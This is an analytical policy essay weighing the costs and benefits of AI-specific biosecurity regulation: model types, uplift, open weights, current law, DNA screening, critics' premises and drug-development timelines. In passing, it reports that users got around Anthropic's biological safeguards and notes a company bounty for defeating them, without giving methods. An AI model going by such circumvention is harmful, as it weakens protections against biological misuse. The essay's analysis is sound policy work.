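# The cost-benefit case against AI-specific biosecurity regulation, and whether such rules would benefit China

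## What AI models do in biology and which rules apply to them

AI-specific biosecurity regulation imposes legal duties concerning an AI model, its training data or people's access to it, to make a biological attack harder to carry out. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) uses "biosecurity" to mean preventing the deliberate or unauthorized creation, acquisition or release of harmful biological agents; biosafety concerns accidents in legitimate research. Governments have for decades regulated dangerous pathogens and the laboratories that hold them, and have more recently turned to companies that sell made-to-order DNA. The dispute is about whether to add duties on AI. Some scientists, analysts and commentators argue that such duties would slow useful research, send work to less regulated countries (China in particular) and prevent few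 attacks. Others reply that a pandemic could do so much harm that even a small reduction in its probability would justify the duties.

### Two kinds of model

A general-purpose model is a large language model, such as ChatGPT or Claude, that answers questions and carries out tasks in many fields, including biology. A typical use in research is troubleshooting. A biologist describes the protocol and result of a failed experiment, and the model lists likely faults and suggests a check for each. Biologists also use these models to search the literature, plan experiments and write code.

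A biological design tool is an AI model trained on biological data, such as protein or genome sequences, that predicts or designs biological molecules. Evo 2, which the Arc Institute, Stanford University and the chip designer Nvidia announced in February 2025, learned from more than 128,000 genomes. Geneticists can use it to judge whether an unfamiliar mutation in a gene related to breast cancer is likely to cause disease. *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, a report from the Washington policy institute CSIS, puts its accuracy on that task at 90 percent. The best-known biological design tool is AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence and won its developers a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

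A general-purpose model might help a novice do what experts can already do, whereas a biological design tool might let an expert make something worse than anything now known. A handful of technology companies build the leading language models. Halstead's *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* points out that the biological tools come from a fairly large number of research groups in many countries, which often build them cheaply and have a strong habit of publishing everything. Chan and colleagues cite a survey that counted 1,107 such tools across 76 countries. They add a technical difference that matters for any rule: developers can train a chatbot to refuse a request, but a model that works on DNA or protein sequences has no representation of its user's intent, and so has no basis for refusing.

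The distinction between the two is already becoming less clear. CRISPR-GPT, a system built on language models, plans gene-editing experiments and designs the molecules they need, and junior researchers have used it to edit genes successfully. As such systems improve, people who could not operate a design tool on their own may be able to use one by typing a request in plain English. A law that covers only one kind of model will be hard to apply to these hybrids.

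### Dual-use, uplift, marginal risk and open weights

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) notes in *Biosecurity for Synthetic Nucleic Acid Sequences* that almost everything in this field, including the DNA itself, is dual-use, meaning it can be used both for beneficial work and to cause harm. Chan and colleagues give a chemical example in which researchers redirected a model built for drug discovery and within hours had a list of tens of thousands of candidate toxic molecules. Halstead thinks governments will therefore find it difficult to reduce misuse without interfering to some extent with benign work. Much of the cost side of the cost-benefit argument follows from this difficulty.

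Uplift is the increase in a person's chance of completing a task with an AI model, compared with the same person using other resources. For example, if 10 in 100 novices could finish a task with a search engine and 15 in 100 could finish it with a model, the uplift would be five percentage points. A novice can attempt a task for the first time only once, so researchers usually split volunteers at random into a group with the model and a group without it. A model's high score on a biology test shows that it can answer the questions, but not whether a person with those answers could do the lab work.

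Marginal risk is the risk a model adds to what would exist without it. Some risk exists already. Halstead estimates that thousands of people can create viruses from scratch without AI tools, and that the price of gene synthesis fell by a factor of 1,000 between 2000 and 2016. A model can provide large uplift but add little risk if it helps people who have no wish to harm anyone, or helps with one step of a project that then fails at the next. A modest gain for a well-equipped group with harmful intent might add more risk than a large gain for an amateur.

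Anyone can download, run and alter the trained parameters ("weights") of an open-weight model. A developer that keeps the weights on its own computers can monitor users, block requests and close accounts. After an open release it can do none of this, and users can often remove the safeguards it trained in. In the survey that Chan and colleagues cite, 82.5 percent of 57 state-of-the-art biological tools had at least one open-source component, and 61.5 percent of the tools it classed as potentially dangerous were fully open-source.

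### From a design on a screen to a laboratory

Suppose a university group wants a protein that sticks to a marker on tumour cells, as a first step towards a drug. A student asks a general-purpose model to summarize the literature on the marker and write code for the data. She then runs a design tool such as RFdiffusion, which generates protein structures to fit a chosen target, and uses AlphaFold to check which candidates are likely to fold as intended. So far the project exists only as computer files. The group converts the best candidates into DNA sequences and sends them to a synthesis company, which makes and ships the DNA. In the laboratory, the group puts the DNA into harmless bacteria, which produce the proteins, and the student tests whether each one binds to the marker. Some do not, and the group uses her measurements to design the next round.

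Rules can act at four points along this route. The first is the training data, where a government could restrict which pathogen data developers may use or who may obtain it. The developers of Evo 2 voluntarily left out the genomes of viruses known to infect humans. The second is the model and access to it, where a law might require tests before release, reports to an agency, identity checks on users or closed weights. The third is DNA synthesis, which turns a file into a physical molecule. Synthesis screening means checking orders for custom DNA or RNA, and the customers who place them, before delivery. The fourth is the laboratory, where governments license work with dangerous pathogens, review risky experiments and set conditions on funding.

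Rules on training data, models and access to models are AI-specific, but rules on DNA synthesis and laboratories are not, even when a government tightens them because of AI. *Deterrence by Resilience*, a Harvard report (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026), divides prevention in much the same way. It treats general-purpose models, biological data and biological AI tools separately, and groups synthesis with laboratories. People on both sides of the debate often fail to distinguish AI-specific rules from the others, yet many people oppose every AI-specific rule and still want compulsory DNA screening.

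### The law on AI models

The table gives the position in December 2026. China regulates AI services and biotechnology under laws of its own.

| Measure | Where it acts | Status |
|---|---|---|
| US executive order on AI (2023) | Model | Revoked January 2025 |
| California's frontier-AI law | Model | Binding since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Model | Enacted; takes effect January 2027 |
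| EU AI Act, general-purpose model duties | Model | Binding since August 2025 |
| US DNA-screening policy (November 2026) | DNA synthesis | Condition of federal funding; full force October 2027 |
| S. 3741 and H.R. 10197 (US Congress) | DNA synthesis | Proposed |
| EU Biotech Act, screening duties | DNA synthesis | Proposed |
| UK screening guidance | DNA synthesis | Voluntary |
| US policy on high-risk research (July 2026) | Laboratory | Condition of federal funding |

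The United States once had a federal rule that singled out biological models. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report to the government on any model trained primarily on biological sequence data using more than 10^23 floating-point operations, a measure of total computation. They had to describe their development plans, their efforts to find dangerous capabilities and how they protected the model against theft. Halstead counted only three publicly known models that appeared to exceed the threshold. The order did not require anyone to withhold a model. President Trump revoked it on January 20, 2025, and Congress has not replaced it. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026), updated on November 16, finds no federal statute that establishes broad regulatory authority over AI, in biology or in general.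 The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 encourages federal agencies to evaluate models for biological risks but does not bind developers.

Some states have gone further. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations and places its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a framework for handling catastrophic risks, comply with it, and report serious safety incidents to the state. The Act's definition of catastrophic risk includes expert-level help in making or releasing a biological weapon. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Hochul signed in December 2025, imposes broadly similar duties from January 1, 2027.

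The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation and publish a summary of their training content. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses "systemic risk". Providers of such models must also run tests, including adversarial ones, reduce the systemic risks they find, report serious incidents and secure the models against theft. A voluntary code of practice, which companies can sign to show compliance, lists biological weapons among the risks to assess.

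Biological design tools mostly fall outside these rules. Halstead argued soon after the AI Act passed that many of them perform too narrow a range of tasks to count as general-purpose. Halstead also argued that the Act's separate list of "high-risk" uses would not cover them, because it depends on the developer's intended use and no developer intends their tool for making weapons. The European Commission's later guidelines support the first argument, since they treat the ability to generate language, images or video as the sign of a general-purpose model. The Act also exempts models that developers build and put into service solely for scientific research.

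The computation thresholds have a similar effect. The largest version of Evo 2 has 40 billion parameters and was trained on about nine trillion letters of DNA. By the usual rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per letter, its training took roughly 2 × 10^24 operations. That is about twenty times the threshold in the revoked American order, but about a fifth of the European threshold and a fiftieth of California's. Halstead doubts that computation is a good guide to how dangerous a biological tool is, because these tools do such different things.

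The United Kingdom has no statute that regulates AI models for biology. The government's AI Security Institute, founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, tests leading models for biological and other risks, but it relies on developers' cooperation and cannot block a release.

### The law on DNA orders and laboratories

American rules on synthetic DNA grew out of voluntary practice. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces them to the chemical synthesis of poliovirus in 2002, after which private groups developed screening software for companies to use voluntarily. In April 2024 the White House issued a framework that required recipients of federal life-science funding to buy only from suppliers that followed its screening practices (ASPR, *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*). An executive order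 of May 2025 told agencies to revise or replace that framework, but the replacement took a long time to appear.

The new DNA screening policy arrived on November 5, 2026, fifteen months after the order's deadline. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a security non-profit, describes its terms. Federally funded researchers must buy synthetic DNA, synthetic RNA and benchtop synthesizers (machines that make DNA in the lab) only from certified suppliers. Suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the letters of the genetic code, with software that NIST has verified. They must also check customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. Benchtop synthesizers must not run jobs that a verified screener hasn't authorized. Researchers who violate the policy can lose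 current funding and up to five years of eligibility, and the violation can count against their whole institution.

The policy doesn't cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals, and a later administration can rewrite it. It isn't specific to AI, although the White House wrote it with the convergence of AI and biology in mind. The Congressional Research Service notes that suppliers and their customers are responsible for complying, and not necessarily AI model developers.

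Two bills in Congress would extend screening to the private market. The Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026 (S. 3741), from Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar, would direct the Commerce Department to require gene-synthesis companies to screen orders and customers, according to National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026). It would also order a review of the scattered federal powers over biosecurity. A summary by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, puts the maximum penalties at $500,000 for individuals and $750,000 for organizations. The House bill, H.R. 10197, dates from August 31, 2026, and PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th) Congressional Activities* lists it as referred to the Committee on Energy and Commerce. Both bills will lapse unless Congress passes them before its term ends in early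 January 2027. NTI is already urging sponsors to merge them and try again in the next Congress.

In July 2026, the House passed a milder bill, the Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act (H.R. 3029), which would support voluntary standards for nucleic acid synthesis. The House Science, Space, and Technology Committee's *H.R. 3029, the Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act* describes the bill as strengthening biosecurity "without regulation".

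In June 2026 the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI joined Nobel laureates and DNA manufacturers in an open letter asking Congress to make screening of DNA synthesis orders compulsory, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). The AI companies may favour the rule because it would bind others. That would not explain the support of the manufacturers who signed, because they would have to do the screening. However, a common rule would also protect them from competitors who skip the checks.

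Outside the United States, screening is at an earlier stage. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act that would require suppliers of synthetic DNA to screen orders and customers, but the European Parliament and the member states' governments must adopt it before it takes effect. The British government issued voluntary screening guidance in October 2024. Hopkins (2026) suggests in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that American requirements could spread abroad on their own, since foreign suppliers would have to meet them to sell to American customers.

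The strongest American law at the laboratory stage is the Federal Select Agent Program, which controls a list of dangerous agents and toxins. According to the Congressional Research Service, it is the only overarching federal biosafety and biosecurity law with enforceable legal penalties. A July 2026 policy also bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", which roughly means experiments that could make a biological agent more harmful, more transmissible or harder to treat, with significant consequences for society. Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* reports that institutions must now assess all their life-science research against the new criteria, which is a considerable burden. The policy covers laboratory work that starts from a computer-generated design, but it covers purely computational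 research, including the development of biological models, only if the project involves a country or institution of concern.

### Company safeguards and rules that do not exist yet

When a chatbot won't answer a biologist's question about a virus, the reason is usually company policy. OpenAI published a framework in May 2026 describing how it assesses and limits biological and other risks, and it offers up to $50,000 to people who can defeat ChatGPT's biological safeguards. Anthropic reported in September that some users had got around its safeguards. It described them as working scientists and did not assert that they meant harm. The Congressional Research Service classifies such measures as self-governance. Companies can loosen, tighten or drop them, although California requires large developers to comply with the frameworks they publish. Even there, the company decides what most of the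 safeguards are. The safeguards impose real costs on researchers, which are evidence of what a similar legal duty might do but should not be counted as costs of regulation.

Critics who say that AI-specific rules will slow biology are mostly predicting the effects of stricter rules that nobody has adopted. Halstead raises the possibility that governments will one day need to approve especially risky biological tools before publication. Anthropic proposed in June 2026 that frontier developers should have to test for catastrophic risks, mitigate them, publish the findings and answer to a government agency. A bill pending in Congress (S. 3952) would guard against the use of AI to develop biological and other weapons. None of the AI laws now in force in the United States or the European Union requires a scientist to obtain a licence before training, publishing or using a biological design tool,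 and the United Kingdom has no AI law in force.

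## The argument against AI-specific rules, premise by premise

Few opponents of AI-specific rules set out their whole argument in one place. A full version, drawn from what several of them have written, has four premises:

1. AI-specific rules would slow valuable research.
2. AI adds little to the danger of a biological attack, because the hard steps are physical.
3. Work and users would move to less regulated places, China above all.
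4. Rules that ignore which technology a person used, such as compulsory DNA screening, would do the job at lower cost.

Therefore, AI-specific rules cost more than they save.

### What the conclusion depends on

A rule saves more than it costs if r × (1 − L) > C. Here r is the expected harm the rule would prevent if nobody could avoid complying, and L is leakage, the share of that benefit lost because activity moves to places or models the rule does not cover. C is the rule's cost, including slower research. Suppose a rule could prevent $10 billion of expected harm a year, with 40 percent leakage. It would still prevent $6 billion of expected harm a year, and would be worth having if it cost less than that.

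The conclusion depends on the claim that rules slow research or have some other drawback, because any benefit would justify a rule with no drawbacks. The critic also has to show that the benefit is small, and could use any of the other three premises to do so.

If AI adds little danger, r is small. But "little danger" has to mean little expected harm, which is probability multiplied by damage, not just a low probability.

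L rises if activity moves abroad. Unless nearly everything leaks, this strengthens the case against the rules but isn't enough to make it alone. L doesn't depend on which country the activity moves to, because a would-be attacker can escape an American rule as easily with a French open-weight model as with a Chinese one. A move to China does affect the cost side of the analysis for people who count a Chinese lead in biotechnology as a loss.

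Even if technology-neutral rules such as DNA screening are better value than a rule on AI models, a government might still sensibly adopt both. Screening weakens the case for the AI rule only if it is in force and removes most of the risk the AI rule would address. The American screening policy of November 2026 doesn't cover privately funded buyers.

The first two premises are also in tension. If slow laboratory work limits what AI can do for an attacker, it should also limit what AI can do for a cancer researcher, and then restricting AI would do little harm to research. A critic of AI-specific rules can reply that the same advice is worth more to the researcher, who has a laboratory and trained colleagues, than to the typical would-be attacker, who has neither. This is a good reply for amateurs, but it fails for a state programme or a well-equipped group, which also has a laboratory.

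### Who holds which premise

An anonymous biologist wrote the angriest version of the argument, *Anthropic, please don’t ruin bio for everyone*, which the blogger Cremieux published in June 2026. The biologist complains that the safeguards on Anthropic's model Fable 5 blocked questions about personal health and undergraduate coursework, and fears a law that would make every developer copy them. Interviews for NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026) give some independent support to a milder form of this complaint, suggesting that model safeguards often restrict beneficial use. NTI campaigns for stronger biosecurity, so it has little reason to exaggerate the problem.

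The biologist's argument about danger is that progress in biology depends on slow sampling from complex living systems, which no amount of reasoning can replace. Yet the same post says that frontier models could save millions of lives, so it is subject to the tension between the first two premises. The post mentions China only in a parenthesis, where the biologist says that, because of Chinese models, any regulation would delay access to frontier capabilities by less than a year. This claim is about people switching models, not laboratories moving. A delay of some months would have some value if defenders used the time. The post proposes no alternative rule. Its sponsor, Mechanize, makes software that AI companies use to train their models.

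The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, made a calmer case in April 2024 in *The Shift in Rhetoric on AI and Biothreats Is a Lesson*. Experts warned in 2023 that chatbots would make bioterrorism easy, but within a year, studies from the research organisation RAND and from OpenAI had found little or no added risk. ITIF argues that if legislators had acted on the early warnings by, for example, banning open-source language models, they would have stifled innovation without dealing with the core problem. It prefers to strengthen existing technology-neutral biosecurity policies.

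The models in those studies are now old. *Biological risk and the AI capability shift* (2026), a University of Virginia summary of that year's International AI Safety Report, describes a "fundamental shift" in AI's relationship with biological research over the previous year. ITIF's lesson could still hold, since a ban written for the chatbots of 2023 might have been the wrong rule even if the danger later became real.

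Dean Ball, a policy analyst, emphasized technology-neutral rules the most. In early 2024 he argued in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, that AI is the wrong layer of the production chain to regulate, because nobody can enforce a rule on software against people who already intend to break the law. The data and code for training biological models are free online, and one model that designs mRNA sequences cost about $1,000 in cloud computing to train. Ball thought the United States would need something like China's internet firewall to keep such tools from a malicious person. He would instead control physical equipment and services, through export rules for DNA synthesizers, compulsory screening, and identity checks at data centres and automated laboratories.

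Ball's argument is strong against rules that try to cover everyone, but weaker against a rule that covers only the few companies at the frontier. Such a rule could delay the spread of the most capable models until open models caught up. Ball considered that delay short, but he did not claim that work would move to China.

Ball has since dropped the claim that AI adds little danger, and he still wants Congress to act on DNA orders. When he signed the June 2026 letter on DNA screening from the Foundation for American Innovation, where he is a senior fellow, he wrote that he and many others expect a "Mythos moment" in biology soon, referring to Anthropic's Claude Mythos, whose skill at finding software flaws made cyberattacks an urgent political issue. He has another reason for caution about governing AI early. He told 80,000 Hours, which describes him as the main staff writer of the White House's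 AI Action Plan, that he fears locking in a bad arrangement.

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefense scholar at George Mason University, gives the fullest defence of the claim that the hard steps are physical. In *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, she argues that weapons programmes have mostly failed because they lacked tacit knowledge (practical skill that people learn by doing and cannot fully write down) and because their parts did not fit together. She worries that exaggerating threats leads to costly, ineffective programmes and limits beneficial uses of technology. She recommends export controls and on-site inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention. However, she objects only to making regulation the first response. If governments regulate AI, she wants them to base the rules on close observation of what scientists can and cannot do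 with it.

| Author | Slows research | Adds little danger | Moves activity abroad | Neutral rules are cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biologist published by Cremieux | Yes | Yes | In passing: Chinese models | No alternative offered |
| ITIF | Yes | Yes, of 2023's chatbots | Not argued | Yes |
| Ball, in Hyperdimensional | Yes | Doubted the danger in 2024; expects it soon in 2026 | Software spreads; no claim about China | Yes, his main point |
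| Ben Ouagrham-Gormley | Briefly | Yes, her main point | Not argued | Prefers export controls and inspections |

None of the four defends the whole argument. The claim about China, so prominent in the wider debate, has the least support among them.

### The case for rules on models

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, accepts much of what the critics say about regulation. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), he writes that rules can reduce a product's benefits and that regulators often lack the information to make good decisions. He thinks laws written in 2023 or 2024 would probably have imposed pointless requirements and missed the main risks, which is why Anthropic at first supported only transparency laws. He now wants independent experts to test the most capable models for four kinds of risk, including biological weapons, and wants the government to be able to block releases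 that pose unacceptable risks.

He justifies the change by saying that the risks have arrived, but his evidence is mainly about cyberattacks. He says only that biological risks "may soon follow". Anyone who thinks biology is harder to automate than hacking can accept everything he says about Mythos and still doubt that biosecurity rules are needed now.

Amodei answers the claim that AI adds little danger by pointing to scale. In a January 2026 essay quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he says he would bet against attacks starting as soon as they become widely possible. But over several years and across millions of people, he sees a serious risk of a major attack, with casualties potentially in the millions. The total risk can be large even if the average user poses a negligible one. His argument still requires that AI could help at least a few of those people complete the physical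 steps.

To limit the burden of regulation, Anthropic's policy framework (2026) proposes covering only developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research. No university laboratory is near these thresholds. The rules could still affect universities indirectly, because a company that must show its model is safe has a reason to block more questions. Anthropic, like its competitors, has a commercial stake in such rules.

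*AI and biosecurity* (2024), published in *Science* by Bloomfield, Pannu and colleagues, proposed that a federal agency evaluate a narrow class of advanced biological models before release. The agency could impose safety measures, such as limits on access. The class would include models trained with more than about 10^26 operations on very large amounts of biological data, and models trained with less computation on especially sensitive data, such as data linking viral genes to the capacity for pandemic spread. Three of the paper's ten authors had helped create Evo, the predecessor of Evo 2. Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on AI risk, supported several of the others.

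The proposal is narrow enough that even Evo 2 would probably fall outside both criteria, given its computation and training data. But a narrow rule can also cover the wrong models. Nathan Benaich's investment firm, which backs AI drug-design companies, points out in Air Street Press that the largest version of the protein model ESM3 only marginally outperformed a model about 150 times smaller on some tasks. The sensitive-data criterion therefore matters more than the computation criterion, and OODA Loop's *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* reports that more than 100 researchers have endorsed controls on certain biological data.

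Bloomfield and colleagues also answer the two remaining premises, about developers moving abroad and about cheaper alternatives. Of the 59 publications they examined describing biological models, 58 percent had a US author and 14 percent had an author in China. Of the 20 models that used the most computation, 18 involved a US author. An American rule would therefore have reached most of the leading work in 2024, although these figures don't show where developers would go once a rule existed. As for cheaper alternatives, Bloomfield and colleagues support compulsory DNA screening but consider it insufficient, because some dangerous orders could still escape detection. CSIS likewise recommends government testing of leading biological design tools alongside better screening. Both treat control of the physical steps as a complement to rules on models, rather than a substitute for them as Ball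 does.

### Who has to prove what

The biologist puts the burden of proof on whoever wants a rule, arguing that companies generally build products to satisfy customers, so we should presume that a new product does not need preemptive regulation. That presumption is sensible for most products, but we can learn little from the record of ordinary products about rare ones that might kill millions.

A stronger complaint is that outsiders can't inspect the tests behind Anthropic's warnings. The biologist examined BioMysteryBench, a set of biology problems that Anthropic did release, and reported errors, including a question about a "human organ" whose data contained mouse genes. The biologist hadn't checked every problem and allowed that the unseen biosecurity tests might be fine. The complaint is a good reason not to take a company's word for the danger, but critics of regulation tend to overlook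 that it is also a reason for independent testing. Under Anthropic's framework, outside evaluators would see unredacted risk reports and publish their disagreements.

Some of the dispute disappears once we separate the duty to produce evidence from the question of who loses when the evidence is unclear. If nobody has to test a model until someone proves it is dangerous, much of the evidence may never be produced. Bloomfield and colleagues would make developers submit certain models for evaluation, but would have officials decide on restrictions "with a presumption toward openness", so the government would have to justify any limit on a model. Under one option in Anthropic's framework, the agency could impose a remedy only by going to court.

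The biologist also argues for waiting because models improve gradually, so governments can respond as dangers appear. That works only if governments respond quickly enough, and the new American policy on DNA screening arrived long after its deadline even though screening has unusually broad support. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* argues for building testing capacity in advance, because policymakers often react only after a release surprises them. Experts also disagree about how much time there is. According to War on the Rocks, the US National Academies suggested in March 2025 that current limitations ruled out the design of pandemic pathogens in the near term, a more cautious view than Bloomfield and colleagues had taken seven months earlier.

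Mistakes are hard to reverse whether governments regulate too much or too little. Ball fears a bad regulatory system that nobody can dismantle, but nobody can recall model weights or dangerous data after publication either. American states have so far tended toward Ball's position. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that the strictest state proposals on AI failed, while modest ones that follow existing industry practice became law.

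### Aircraft, medicines and cryptography

Amodei compares AI to cars, aircraft and medicines, which are essential to a modern economy but can kill many people if designed or operated badly. His model is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft. The biologist accepts that some certification of aircraft is probably good, but replies that the Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 lowered prices while flying stayed very safe. That law removed federal control over fares and routes but left the FAA's safety rules in place. Its results are therefore evidence against economic regulation, and if anything suggest that strict safety rules can coexist with a competitive industry.

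The aviation comparison has a different weakness. An aircraft inspector looks for ways a machine might fail, and crashes provide data on whether the inspections work. With a biological model, the worry is that it will work well for someone with bad intentions, and there is no record of AI-enabled pandemics to check a test against. Ball prefers to compare AI models to biology textbooks. Public schools choose which textbooks to use, but the government doesn't forbid anyone from publishing others. The comparison fits an open-weight model fairly well, since people can copy both freely, but a textbook can't suggest changes to a reader's failed experiment.

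The biologist says that India and Turkey control medicines less strictly than the United States does, yet misuse of medicines is not a major cause of death there. The post gives no figures. Even if the claim is right, misusing a medicine mostly harms the person who takes it, whereas a pathogen spreads to others. Antibiotics are a closer parallel, because careless use breeds resistant bacteria that infect people who never took the drug.

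Medicines are an awkward example for Amodei too, because he complains in the same essay that drug candidates typically take seven to eight years to get through the regulatory process, and he wants faster approval. He distinguishes AI, whose risks are new and fast-moving, from the products AI helps to create, where he worries more about delay. He may be right, but he is conceding that a regulator founded for good safety reasons can seriously obstruct medical progress.

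The biologist's best example is cryptography. The US government once classed strong encryption software as a munition and restricted its export, then moved most of it to milder controls in 1996 and relaxed those further in 2000. Like an AI model, encryption software is information that people can copy across borders. Bloomfield and colleagues warn that differences between national encryption rules led to regulatory arbitrage, where companies or users choose the most lenient country, and conclude that governments should coordinate their rules. The comparison is weaker on the size of the harm, because encryption mostly protects its users and the government's main fear was losing access to communications. Amodei thinks that severe biological risks would favour the attacker and could be harder to manage than cyber risks.

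The biologist also uses cryptography to illustrate survivor bias, arguing that we remember aircraft certification because it lasted and forget the controls that governments abandoned. This is a fair criticism of any argument that lists only successful regulators. But a list of abandoned rules would be just as selective, and so would one that left out harmful products that governments regulated too late, such as leaded petrol. A proper test would start from all the rules that governments considered for new technologies, including those they rejected, and compare the results. Neither Amodei nor the biologist attempts this. Aviation allows a small version of the test, since Congress ended control of fares and routes but kept safety certification. That comparison favours rules aimed at a specific physical danger, though it cannot show whether a rule on biological models would be such a rule.

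## How biology research is done and where AI speeds it up

How much a rule on AI could slow biology depends largely on how much AI speeds it up. So far, AI has greatly shortened some of the work done on computers, but most of the time and money in biology goes to growing cells, studying animals and running trials in patients.

### Design, build, test, learn

Biologists who engineer cells and proteins repeat the same cycle as the student with the tumour-binding protein. They design something, build it, test it, and learn from the measurements what to try next. According to the National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), projects today need many rounds before a design performs well enough.

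AI helps most with designing and learning. The National Academies say that design tools can produce thousands of candidate drug molecules in days, work that would probably take researchers years. The tools are also getting faster. NTI reports that RFdiffusion3, which the University of Washington released in December 2025, runs about ten times as fast as its predecessor.

The help from general-purpose models is harder to measure. The experts NTI interviewed, who are not a representative sample of biologists, said scientists use these models mainly as "thought partners" that summarize the literature and suggest better questions, and much less to carry out research autonomously. They also said AI coding agents have made computational biology accessible to more people. Both uses could make biologists more productive without shortening any step that an outsider could time.

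Building and testing are physical work. McCarty explains in *Levers for Biological Progress* that copying a piece of DNA and inserting it into cells, which almost every molecular biology experiment requires, takes up to a week. Each of the several steps takes between a few hours and a day. Then the cells have to grow. The laboratory bacterium *E. coli* divides about every 20 minutes in ideal conditions, but human cells divide about once a day. Growing a thousand times as many cells takes ten divisions, or under four hours for bacteria and ten days for human cells.

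Researchers can't skip the testing, because nobody can yet predict reliably what a cell will do. McCarty gives the example of moving a plant gene into *E. coli*. Even for this routine change, the only way to find out whether the bacterium will make a working protein is to try it. When an experiment fails, the cause may not be in the data. McCarty quotes a laboratory head whose team spent six months discovering that a chemical from a rubber gasket was leaking into their samples. A model given only the team's measurements would have had trouble identifying the leak.

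Robots can do some of the building and testing. In 2025 the National Academies found that automated laboratories were usually designed for one kind of job and still needed a lot of capital and human input. In 2026 experts interviewed by NTI described similar limits in cloud laboratories, which customers control over the internet. These laboratories can automate a particular workflow but can't switch between tasks as a human researcher does.

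### From a drug target to an approved medicine

Drug development starts with a target, usually a protein in the body whose activity seems to affect a disease. Researchers look for a molecule that acts on the target, then test it in cells and animals. Phase 1 trials mainly test the drug's safety in a small group of people, Phase 2 trials look for signs that it works, and Phase 3 trials compare it with an existing treatment or a placebo in a larger group. A regulator then reviews the results.

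*Costs of Drug Development and Research and Development Intensity in the US* (Sertkaya, Beleche and colleagues, 2024) estimates how long each stage takes and what it costs, using data from 2000 to 2018 that included thousands of trial contracts. The table gives the paper's averages, with costs in 2018 dollars.

| Stage | Months until the next stage | Direct cost | Chance of advancing | What mostly sets the pace |
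|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory and animal studies | 31 | $12 million | 68% | Cell growth, animal studies |
| Phase 1 | 17 | $7 million | 60% | About 50 people per trial |
| Phase 2 | 27 | $21 million | 36% | About 235 people per trial |
| Phase 3 | 26 | $89 million | 66% | About 630 people per trial |
| Regulator's review | 16 | $3 million | 88% | Assessment of the evidence |

The stages in the table add up to just under ten years, and only 8.5 percent of the drugs that start the first stage are approved. Part of the search for the molecule happens before that stage. *From Lab to Clinic*, a review of AI in drug discovery, puts the time from initial discovery to approval at 10 to 15 years.

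Sertkaya and colleagues put the average cost of a successful drug, including studies after approval, at $173 million. That rises to $516 million when the cost of failed drugs is included, and to $879 million after adding the return investors could have earned elsewhere. Mulcahy, Rennane and colleagues (2025), in *Use of Clinical Trial Characteristics to Estimate Costs of New Drug Development*, used company accounts and trial records instead. For 38 drugs approved in 2019, they found a median cost of $708 million but a mean of $1.31 billion, because a few very expensive drugs raise the mean.

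Trials have not become quicker since. IQVIA's *Accelerating Drug Development from First in Human to Approval* (2026) puts the median time for clinical development at 10 years in 2025. IQVIA, which runs trials for drug companies, had reported 9.7 years for 2023 and 8.9 for 2024, according to the trade magazine Applied Clinical Trials (2026). All three figures exceed the total of roughly seven years for the trial and review stages in the table, though the data and methods differ. Finding patients is one cause of delay. The median enrolment time was more than 16 months in 2025, according to IQVIA's *Therapeutic Areas Driving Clinical Trial Growth* (2026).

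A drug approved in 2025 after ten years of development entered its first trial around 2015, before any of the tools described here existed. These numbers therefore do not prove that AI has failed to speed up medicine.

### What a faster design step is worth

Speeding up one step in a sequential job gains little if the other steps take as long as before. Economists would call the steps complementary. The biologist published by Cremieux applies this idea to drugs, arguing that a perfect one may exist among some 10^60 possible molecules but that finding it takes slow experiments.

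If a step takes up a share s of the total time, and AI cuts that step's time by a fraction c, the total falls by a fraction s × c. Suppose a ten-year programme spends one year on design and AI cuts design time by 90 percent, about the same proportion as the jump from the old RFdiffusion to the new one. The programme then takes 9.1 years, so making design ten times as fast makes the whole programme only about 10 percent faster. Even instant design would leave nine years of other work. If design originally took two of the ten years, the same 90 percent cut would shorten the programme to 8.2 years.

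In *Medical AI isn't the bottleneck to medical progress*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) take the idea much further, arguing that the main constraint on medicine is the size of the world economy. Their example is the MRI scanner. Nobody could have mass-produced it in 1925, however much they spent on medical research, because it needs liquid helium, sensitive radio electronics and cheap computers. The argument is persuasive for new kinds of machine but less so for drugs, because the industry that makes and tests them already exists.

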